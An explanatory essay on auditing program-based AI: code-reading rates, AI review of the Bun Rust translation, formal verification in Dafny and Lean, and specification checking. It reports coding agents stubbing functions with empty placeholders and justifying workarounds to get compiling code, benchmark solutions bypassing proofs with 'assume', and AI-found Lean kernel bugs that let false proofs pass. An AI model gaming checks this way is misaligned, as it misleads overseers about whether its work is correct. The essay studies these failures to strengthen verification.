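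Grand and colleagues measured how the names affected a language model's ability to solve tasks with the library. The model solved 76% of text-editing tasks without a library and 53% with a library of numbered routines. AutoDoc's names and descriptions raised that to 63%, recovering less than half of the loss. On drawing tasks, the numbered library reduced the score from 32% to 21%, and AutoDoc made no difference.

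These results show that names matter to a language model. Names probably matter to people too, but Grand and colleagues did not test that. The models were from 2023, and newer ones should write better documentation.

Better models can still give routines misleading names, because nothing forces a name to be true. AutoDoc gave two polygon-drawing routines names that described their movements and didn't mention polygons. It also took a description that was right for one routine and repeated it in the descriptions of others, where it was ambiguous or wrong. A misleading name is more dangerous than an uninformative one like `fn_43`, because the reader may trust it and skip the code. Tests won't catch it, because a name's meaning doesn't affect how the program runs.

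In *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025), 22 students repaired faulty programs, most of which had comments written by language models. The researchers generated the comments before they planted the bugs, so that a mismatch between comment and code would help the students. AutoDoc, by contrast, describes a synthesized routine as it is, including any fault. If a routine was supposed to match all five vowels but left out *u*, accurate documentation would say that it matches four, and only a reader who knew the intended behaviour would notice the mistake.

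Ai and colleagues' trial is another reason to test explanations on people. Three language models rated the machine-written explanations above simple templates that had helped people in earlier studies on other tasks. Some highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, which Ai and colleagues considered a critical error, and human experts had to filter them out. The models that wrote and judged the explanations are no longer current, but better ratings from newer judges would not show that people had learned more.

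### How long reading takes

Even clear code takes time to read. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two data sets covering 371 and 246 programs, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective speed for a reviewer working alone. At that speed, reviewers found more than half of the defects but could still miss a large share.

A ten-month study at Cisco, the network equipment company, gives a slightly faster rate. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers and recommends reviewing at most 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes at a time. The analysis came from Smart Bear, which sold the review software and so had an interest in showing that light reviews work. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, put the best results in the Cisco study at about 300 lines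 an hour or less.

At that rate, a person could read a small program-based system. The 10,000 lines that Chollet is said to have suggested for the core of an AGI would take about 33 hours. But AI agents already produce much larger programs. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator used about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the current size as about 780,000 lines. (Jarred Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.)

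OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a repository that grew to about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing coding agents. Reading it once at 300 lines an hour would take about 3,300 hours, more than the roughly 2,600 hours that three people work in five months.

| Code | Lines | Hours to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested core of an AGI | 10,000 | 33 |
| Bun before the translation | 535,496 | 1,800 |
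| Bun in Rust | 780,000 | 2,600 |
| Repository written by coding agents | 1,000,000 | 3,300 |
| Huang and colleagues' transformer program before simplification | 16,201,616 | 54,000 |

A reviewer who read the Rust version in three one-hour sessions a day, 220 days a year, would need about four years. More formal methods take longer. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, a lecture slide on team inspections, estimates 40 person-years for a million lines, which would be about 31 person-years for Bun.

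The agents also write faster than people can follow. At their peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, so 260 people would have to read continuously at 300 lines an hour to keep up. These reading rates are for finding defects in one piece of code after another. Understanding how 780,000 lines work together is a different task and may take much longer.

### Having AI do the reading

An AI that can write this much code can also read it. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change in the translation, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. They saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning. Sumner did not read the whole translation, but read a good deal of it next to the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

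The reviewers found serious mistakes in code that looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. The code also had to pass Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. At least 19 new faults still got past both the reviewers and the tests.

One of them shows why code that looks right can still be wrong. In the Zig version, a single line added a file and checked that it had been added correctly. The Rust version looked almost identical. But when Rust builds a program for release, it removes that kind of check along with everything inside it, so the released program never added the file. The version developers used for testing worked normally. A careful person could easily have missed this too.

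The writing agents also took shortcuts when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile. They replaced some functions with empty placeholders and added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, since in this case a detailed explanation from the AI was a sign of bad code.

Video games are a clearer example of AI making programs readable. A finished game contains machine code, without most of the names and structure that its programmers used. Hobbyists used to spend years reconstructing the source code of a single game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that their website, decomp.dev, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had broken down. The site's administrator wrote that AI greatly speeds up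 the work when people guide it and review the code, but also complained that others had rushed out barely functional versions.

The strictest form of this work is matching decompilation. As gambiconf explains in *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, the new source code must compile to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte. A computer can confirm the match, so no one has to trust the AI about it. A match shows that the new code does the same thing as the game, but not that its names and comments describe the game correctly. Many different source files compile to the same bytes, so the code would still match if an AI renamed the function `save_game` to `load_game` everywhere.

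The same distinction applies to other help from AI. If an AI reviewer points to a fault and gives an input that triggers it, anyone can check by running the program on that input, but if it reports no faults, people have to rely on its skill and honesty. Using several reviewers helps less when they are all copies of one model, as they were for Bun, because they are likely to miss the same faults.

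Bun and the games also had originals to compare with. A synthesizer that solves a new problem produces a program with no earlier version, so an AI reviewer has only the specification and the examples to check it against. One way to rely less on reading is to have the AI write a proof that a proof checker can confirm.

### Comparison with neural networks

Comparing a two-step sorting program with a large language model would be unfair because they differ so much in size. On small tasks, researchers can understand both programs and networks, as Huang and colleagues did when they reduced transformers to three lines. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. At large scale, nobody fully understands a frontier language model, and few people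 would try to read a million lines of code.

Code still has a large advantage at that size, because auditors can search it and choose what to read. Rust requires programmers to mark any block of code that could break its memory-safety rules with the word "unsafe". Sumner reports about 27,000 lines in such blocks, or 4% of the Rust code. An auditor looking for memory errors can list all these blocks in seconds and read them in about 90 hours. The Zig version had no such marker, so the advantage depends partly on the language. The marker also helps with only one type of error, and no keyword identifies code that pursues the wrong aim.

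An auditor of code can often list every part of a program that might perform an operation such as deleting a file, and rule out the rest, but no auditor can do this with the weights of a neural network that might contribute to a given behaviour. Interpretability methods can still reveal a good deal about particular behaviours. Researchers can find patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and strengthen or suppress them to see how the output changes. Programs like those of Hayes and colleagues can approximate where a model's attention goes.

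An advantage of language models is that people can ask them questions and read their written reasoning. This is much quicker than reading code, but the answers may not describe what the weights compute. A program's source code determines what it does, apart from the effects of the software and hardware that run it. Only the parts of a program-based AI that are code would have this benefit, so auditors would still need neural interpretability for modules like the ones Chollet plans to use for perception.

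## Proving that a program meets its specification

A careful reader can miss a fault, and so can an AI reviewer. Formal verification sets a higher standard because a proof covers even the inputs nobody would think to try. Until recently, verification took so much expert work that people verified very few programs. Language models now write many of the proofs, so people can verify far more than before.

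### One verified function

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
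    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before the program runs. Here the array must contain at least one number. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when the program finishes. Here no number in the array can be larger than *m*, and *m* must be in the array. Without that last condition, a program that returned the largest number plus one would pass.

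The array could have any length, so Dafny can't check the loop one pass at a time. It relies on the `invariant` lines, which must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. Together they mean that *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers. Dafny has to prove that:

- the invariant is true at the start, when *i* is 1 and *m* is the first number
- each pass keeps it true, because *m* either stays the same (if the next number is no larger) or becomes the next number
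- the postconditions follow at the end, when *i* equals the length of the array and "the first *i* numbers" are all of them.

It also proves that the loop eventually stops and never reads past the end of the array. Dafny passes each claim to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that would make a logical claim false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the claim is true for arrays of every length.

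If a programmer makes the loop stop one number too early, the program still returns 9 for [3, 9, 4], so that test passes. But Dafny reports an error, because the invariant no longer covers the last number when the loop ends.

In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a person or an AI writes out the proof, and a program called the kernel checks it. This takes more work than adding a few invariants, but users have to trust less software. Dafny's users have to trust both the solver and the software that translates programs into claims for it. Lean's developers called Dafny's trusted base "vast" in a 2026 talk, though they have an obvious interest in the comparison.

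### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out any procedure that can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as doubling every number in a list. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that verifying software is hopeless, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

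If a procedure could always recognise list-doubling programs, we could use it to find out whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then doubles the list it was given. This new program doubles lists only if P finishes, so checking whether it doubles lists would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

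Dafny can still verify the program above. The theorem concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every program, whereas Dafny can fail to reach an answer. When that happens, the programmer can add an invariant or rewrite the code so that it is easier to prove correct. A synthesizer could reject any candidate it cannot prove correct, just as it rejects candidates that fail an example. It would then never accept an incorrect program, though it would lose some correct ones.

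A restricted language also makes proof easier. Programs in the four-operation list language have no loops and always finish, so Rice's argument does not apply to them. But many useful programs cannot be written in such a language.

### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

Searching for a proof leads to the same combinatorial explosion as searching for a program. Checking a finished proof only requires confirming each step, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length.

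George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in the 1990s to develop proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so they don't need to trust the sender.

Requiring a proof suits a program-based AI well because the guidance network could remain completely opaque. A bad suggestion would lead to a missing proof, not to the use of a program that violates its specification. But the proof covers only the properties in the specification, so the network would still influence which of the programs that satisfy it is chosen.

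Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. After Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it asked an outside mathematician to examine the 13 million lines of code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory that Anthropic had given the mathematician access to. The mathematician had also isolated the code in a sandbox on their own computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. An auditor of a large AI system would need similar precautions and powerful hardware, preferably not supplied by the developer.

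### How well AI writes verified code

Vericoding means having an AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a given formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool that adds specifications and proofs to Rust, and used the 10,868 that passed its quality checks.

One task is to add two binary numbers, for which MIPS also extracted a program from a neural network. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the inputs. It doesn't include carrying, so the model has to come up with a method and prove that it works.

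The model fills in the missing code and proof. Software then looks for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof. If it finds none, the verifier runs, and any error messages go back to the model for another try. For most tasks, models had five attempts.

They succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version. Adding a description in plain English made no significant difference.

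By May 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve 95.0% of a set of 423 Lean specifications from this benchmark, with up to 50 model calls for each. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, found that newer models alone did not explain the improvement. American closed models did about as well as their predecessors under the original procedure when they did not use extended reasoning. Scores rose sharply when Yao let models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematics library and keep revising. The 2025 figures were therefore partly a measure of how little help the models had. (Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal to distil AI into code, supervised Yao's thesis and is also an author of the benchmark.)

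However, many of the tasks are easy. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in all three languages. One example is the red-black tree, a data structure that rearranges itself to stay balanced as items arrive. Proving that a single rearrangement keeps nearby items in order is fairly easy, but proving that the entire tree stays balanced is much harder because the proof has to account for the whole structure.

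| Test | Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, all tasks | Several | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Yao, 423 specifications | GPT-5.4 | – | – | 95.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 77 algorithms | Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 77 algorithms | GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Zhao and colleagues counted a solution only if a language model judged that it used the requested algorithm. Without this filter, GPT-5.3 Codex's score in Lean would have doubled to 23.4%, and Gemini-3 Flash's score in Dafny would have been 55.8%. Some rejected solutions bypassed the proof, for instance by using Dafny's `assume` command to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested and proved it correct. An auditor can use a text search to reject solutions that contain `assume`, but the simpler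 algorithms did satisfy the specification.

These scores probably understate what AI can do in December 2026. Both models are several generations old, and they had at most 15 rounds to repair their mistakes. Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over those rounds, so more rounds might have raised it further.

*ALGOVERI* covers single algorithms, while a general AI would consist of many interacting parts. *Vero* (2026) tests coding agents on whole repositories, and counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. A safety case needs the same strict rule, because the code may violate any specification left unproved, and that specification could be the most important one.

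### Larger verified programs

Verification used to be slow. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year across landmark projects such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. At that rate, the 10,000-line core that Chollet reportedly suggested would take about four person-years to verify, and the Rust version of Bun would take about 300.

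In 2025 a researcher at the software company Galois had Claude Code formalise an old computer-science paper in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent proved many of the theorems but probably took longer than the researcher would have working alone. The worst delays came from rare conceptual mistakes, which the agent wrote into its comments and later treated as facts.

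In *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on verified programming into Lean and proved that the translations were equivalent to the originals. The models completed 97% without human help. People spent about 15 hours on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years.

The models never succeeded when they had to translate a statement together with more than nine of its dependencies. They did much better when they could treat earlier results as finished. This is encouraging for library learning, because a proof about a new program can rely on what people have already proved about each library routine without re-examining its code.

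Theorem Labs also had an original program to match, so software could generate each specification automatically. A synthesizer would often have no such original. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now writing the specification.

A more practical example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used data compression library zlib that ten AI agents built in Lean in early 2026. They proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. A later version of the theorem replaced the gigabyte limit with one that the user can set.

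Most AI-written software had no proof that it met its specification. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) contrasts the speed of AI coding with the lack of verification. It cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000 and that nobody was formally verifying.

The largest effort so far started from existing software that people had written without proofs in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried were safe, whereas Claude proved that no input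 under 64 MB could cause a crash.

The proofs cover 239 points where the tests feed data into the libraries. For each one, the program must exit normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). This guarantee is much weaker than the one for lean-zip, because a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

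The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical compiled program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. A proof checker can process that much text, though nobody could read it. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

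A 10,000-line program is small compared with these projects. If people could write down what the core of a program-based AI should do, proving that the program does it might no longer be the main obstacle.

### The trusted base

lean-zip soon got a severe test. In April 2026 a researcher removed its theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know that the code was verified, and asked the agent to break it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the agent ran more than 105 million fuzz tests in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

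The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But these sizes are 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If *n* was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, adding 24 gave 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them.

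This is a buffer overflow, a type of bug that attackers often use to take over a program. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. The proofs about lean-zip were still valid, but they depended on the runtime managing memory correctly, which nobody had proved. The same bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files, about which nothing had been proved. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make it request more memory than the computer had and crash. Both bugs surfaced where the program reads files from outside. Proof assistants work best on pure functions, which only turn inputs into outputs, and programmers often leave the code that handles files and networks unverified, even though attackers usually start there.

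Earlier researchers found the same pattern in CompCert. Random testing found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but some in its unverified front end. Proofs seem to work very well on the code they cover, so an auditor should look hardest at everything else.

People can make the trusted base smaller by proving properties of the compiled machine code, as Claude did for the 123 libraries. Nobody then has to trust the compiler, but people must instead trust a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the proof may not hold.

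The proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem can be derived. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

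Several independent programs can check Lean proofs, and one of them, nanoda, did not have this bug. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in its release notes. A second checker therefore makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more such bugs, all of which AI had found by attacking the kernel.

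These bugs rarely mattered while mathematicians were writing the proofs, since few of them would look for a flaw in the kernel. An AI that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means might look for one. If a powerful AI system has to prove that its own code is safe, the checker must withstand deliberate attack.

### Proving things about neural networks directly

Neural networks are also programs of a kind, and researchers can prove things about them without turning them into code. Usually, a verifier is given a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and must either find an allowed input that produces an unsafe output or prove that there is none. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) explains that this problem can be solved exactly for networks made of simple piecewise-linear parts, but that tools often compute approximate bounds instead to save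 time.

These bounds always contain the true value but can be too wide. Suppose the input to a network lies between 0 and 1, and one part of the network subtracts the input from itself. The result is always 0. But a method that tracks each value separately treats the two copies of the input as unrelated numbers, so it can only bound the result between −1 and 1. If an output above 0.5 is unsafe, the method fails to prove that the network is safe, even though it is. More precise methods track how values are related, which takes much more time and memory.

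Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A typical proof shows that a network gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by less than some small amount. This can rule out certain attacks on that photograph, but it doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover any other photograph.

Researchers can now run these analyses on fairly large networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a tool that computes in advance whatever depends only on a network's architecture. Scepter completed a precise analysis called DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that rival tools could handle had about 968,000. A completed analysis may still fail to prove a property because its bounds are too wide. In a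 separate test with a limit of 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties on which an established tool ran out of time.

Verifiers can also test explanations of a network. Hadad and colleagues look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They use a verifier to prove that the circuit and the full network give similar outputs when given the same input, for every input in a continuous region. Circuits found by testing samples could stop matching the network after a minute change to the input. This method could give stronger evidence than sampling that an extracted program matches its network, but so far they have tried it on standard vision models, within small regions.

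Much stronger proofs are possible if someone designs the network to meet a specification. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write networks' weights directly from plain-English descriptions, without any training. The paper proved that 12 of 15 such networks were exactly right on every input in a stated range, and each proof took about a minute of computing time or less. One of the 12 needed a correction first, because the language model had got a constant wrong, which made every date wrong by a day.

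One of these networks checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid. There are 10<sup>16</sup> possible numbers, and testing them all at a million a second would take over 300 years. But different numbers often put the network into the same internal state, so the proof had to cover only 145 states and took a tenth of a second. Another proof showed that a network for finding shortest routes is correct for distances up to 4,096 and wrong beyond that.

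These proofs take little computation, partly because most of the weights are small whole numbers or simple fractions, which a computer can add without rounding. Training normally produces weights with no such pattern. The networks are also tiny, with between 11 and 21,360 non-zero weights. The proofs hold only if the hardware calculates at the expected precision, which many AI chips reduce to gain speed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that for a rule that stands on its own, an ordinary program is simpler than a network.

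*Spec2Weights* suggests that proving a system correct depends more on starting from a precise specification and building the system to keep the proof manageable than on writing it as code. Code still makes the proof much easier, because programmers can divide it into parts and prove each one separately. A network trained on millions of examples usually has neither a specification for the whole task nor parts that match the steps of a proof.

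Some tasks have no precise specification in either form. Nobody can write a formula that separates all pictures with a pedestrian from all pictures without one, so nobody can prove that a program or a network recognises pedestrians correctly. This limits what engineers can prove about perception modules like those in Chollet's plan. They might prove that a car always brakes when its vision network reports a pedestrian, but the proof won't help if the network misses one.

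## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Suppose the Dafny program that finds the largest number in an array had, instead of its two postconditions, only the requirement that the result not be negative. Dafny would then verify a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a valid proof can be worthless.

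Weak specifications are especially dangerous when a synthesizer writes the program. A programmer asked for the maximum will normally write a loop that finds it, even if the formal specification is incomplete. A synthesizer accepts any program that meets the specification, and if it searches shorter programs first, it will test "return 0" long before a loop.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a system in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 short exercises in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in the specification. Another 94.7% had no postcondition at all. Dafny had proved that these programs would finish without errors such as reading past the end of an array,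 but nothing about their answers. The prompt probably caused this, because its worked example had no postcondition either.

The 1.9% figure makes the specifications look slightly worse than they were. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. For example, "The result is twice the input" is a meaningful postcondition that refers to nothing defined elsewhere. The check can also err in the other direction, because a named predicate that is always true would pass it. But even if every postcondition is counted as meaningful, only 5.3% of the accepted programs had one.

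Vempaty and colleagues' own, stricter system rejects programs whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. It produced 1,080 fully verified Rust programs on one set of exercises and 1,545 on another, but 11.5% of the first group and 14.8% of the second failed hidden tests. The researchers can't tell how many failures came from weak specifications, since mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also cause them. Correct code can also have a poor specification. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the second set, only 535 also passed a fuller set of checks, which included running the specification on wrong answers.

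### How to test a specification

A specification is too weak if it accepts a wrong answer and too strong if it rejects a right one. Researchers call these faults unsoundness and incompleteness, but disagree about which is which. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) an incomplete specification rejects right answers, while in *VeriContest* it accepts wrong ones. A specification that is too weak is usually more dangerous, because one that is too strong mostly makes the search discard good programs.

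Preconditions are an exception, because the stricter a precondition is, the fewer inputs the proof covers. If the precondition for finding the maximum required an array with exactly one number, a program that returned the first number would be provably correct.

The most direct test is to run the specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems with specifications in Verus. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. They run this program on wrong answers, and each one it accepts reveals a gap in the specification.

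The wrong answers have to be plausible, because even a poor specification will reject nonsense. Xie and colleagues produced them by mutation, which means making small changes to something correct. A language model wrote five subtly flawed versions of each solution, and a standard tool made further edits to the code. When these did not yield enough wrong answers, the researchers altered correct outputs directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong answers.

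Experts had already reviewed the specifications by hand, but the tests found 60 that were too weak, about 6% of the benchmark. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The specification didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Post2Exe could not translate 15% of the postconditions, such as those about infinitely many values, so people had to check those by reading them.

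Mutation also works on larger software. *P³* (2026) describes changing a library's code and checking whether the library's specification rejects the new behaviour. If it doesn't, no theorem in the specification covers the changed behaviour. A language model also looks for theorems that are trivially true, duplicate another theorem or don't depend on the functions they are meant to describe.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. For *VerusEval*, they collected 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, with specifications written by GPT-4o and other older models. Tests on concrete cases flagged 23.6% of the specifications. Of those that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the benchmark's reference specification. The others may still be correct, because Verus can fail to prove true statements.

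To get a cleaner measurement, Wang and colleagues deliberately damaged specifications known to match the reference. Tests caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions, or about 80%, but none of the 72 that had become too strong. The expected answers in the tests came from a reference program and evidently met the stricter conditions too. In another case, the researchers deleted the condition that *N* must be greater than zero. No test revealed the deletion because every invalid input in the tests also broke some other condition.

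The reference can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 references as suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the repaired version. These specifications are for short, well-understood exercises. The core of a general AI would need a much longer specification, and there would be no reference to compare it with.

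People therefore still have to review specifications, and they can do it more reliably if they judge concrete cases. *AuXSpec* (2026) instructs reviewers to report a specification as too weak only if they can name a value that the specification accepts but that is wrong for the problem. Even someone who has never seen Dafny can then check the report, for example by seeing that 0 is not the largest number in [5, 3, 7]. The hard part is finding such cases, and AI can help by searching for inputs on which two candidate specifications differ.

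Letting a model write the specification for its own program is risky because the specification may omit requirements. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.7-Code produced just as many verified Rust programs with its own specifications as with reference ones, but its own specifications left out many of the requirements. When only programs that were both verified and fully specified counted, the success rate was 34 percentage points lower.

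### Specifications about the world

These specifications all relate a program's outputs to its inputs. But most of what people want from a safe AI concerns the consequences of its outputs, and proving anything about those consequences requires a formal description of the environment.

Mistakes in that description cause trouble even for ordinary software. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested an AI agent on 206 Python programs, half of which had a known bug. The agent had to express each program, its intended property and its environment in Dafny and then prove the property. When the agent did all of this in one go, it "proved" the property for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The buggy programs violated their specifications, so the agent must have misstated the program, the property or the environment in Dafny.

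Lahiri then split the work into stages so that the goal was hidden during translation. With a leading model, this method gave a verdict on 128 of the programs, and 92% of the verdicts were right. Most of the wrong ones came from preconditions that misdescribed how the program would be used.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend verification to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has 17 authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro. It defines a guaranteed safe AI as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts:

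- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows how well the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that is itself an opaque neural network | A probabilistic model of causes and effects that experts have audited | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
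| Specification | A panel of people who judge whether the system is safe | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | A statement of everything people want in every situation |
| Verifier | Informal testing | A search that would eventually try every input | A proof short enough for people to read |

In one example, a self-driving car's specification is a ranked set of rules about driving lawfully and not hitting anyone. The world model covers the road, the weather, the other road users and the rest of the car. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules.

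The rules apply to the whole car and not to its vision network, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This partly solves the problem with perception modules like those in Chollet's plan. But the network's mistakes still matter, so the world model has to represent them realistically.

A safety proof based on a model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for *n* steps if the model is right. Then the real system should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. Someone also has to estimate ε, since it can't be established by proof.

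Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could synthesize the world model as a probabilistic program, which experts could read and correct. However, the framework does not require the AI itself to be readable, just as requiring a proof lets the guidance network stay opaque. Readable code may therefore be more useful in the world model and the specification than in the AI.

The specification gets harder to write as the AI's job gets broader. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

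If developers replace "harm" with something they can measure, such as the number of complaints, a system could keep that number low by making it difficult to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The better a system is at searching for ways to satisfy its specification, the more likely it is to find one that nobody intended.

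### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann singled out two critics as especially substantive: Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson, who wrote the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

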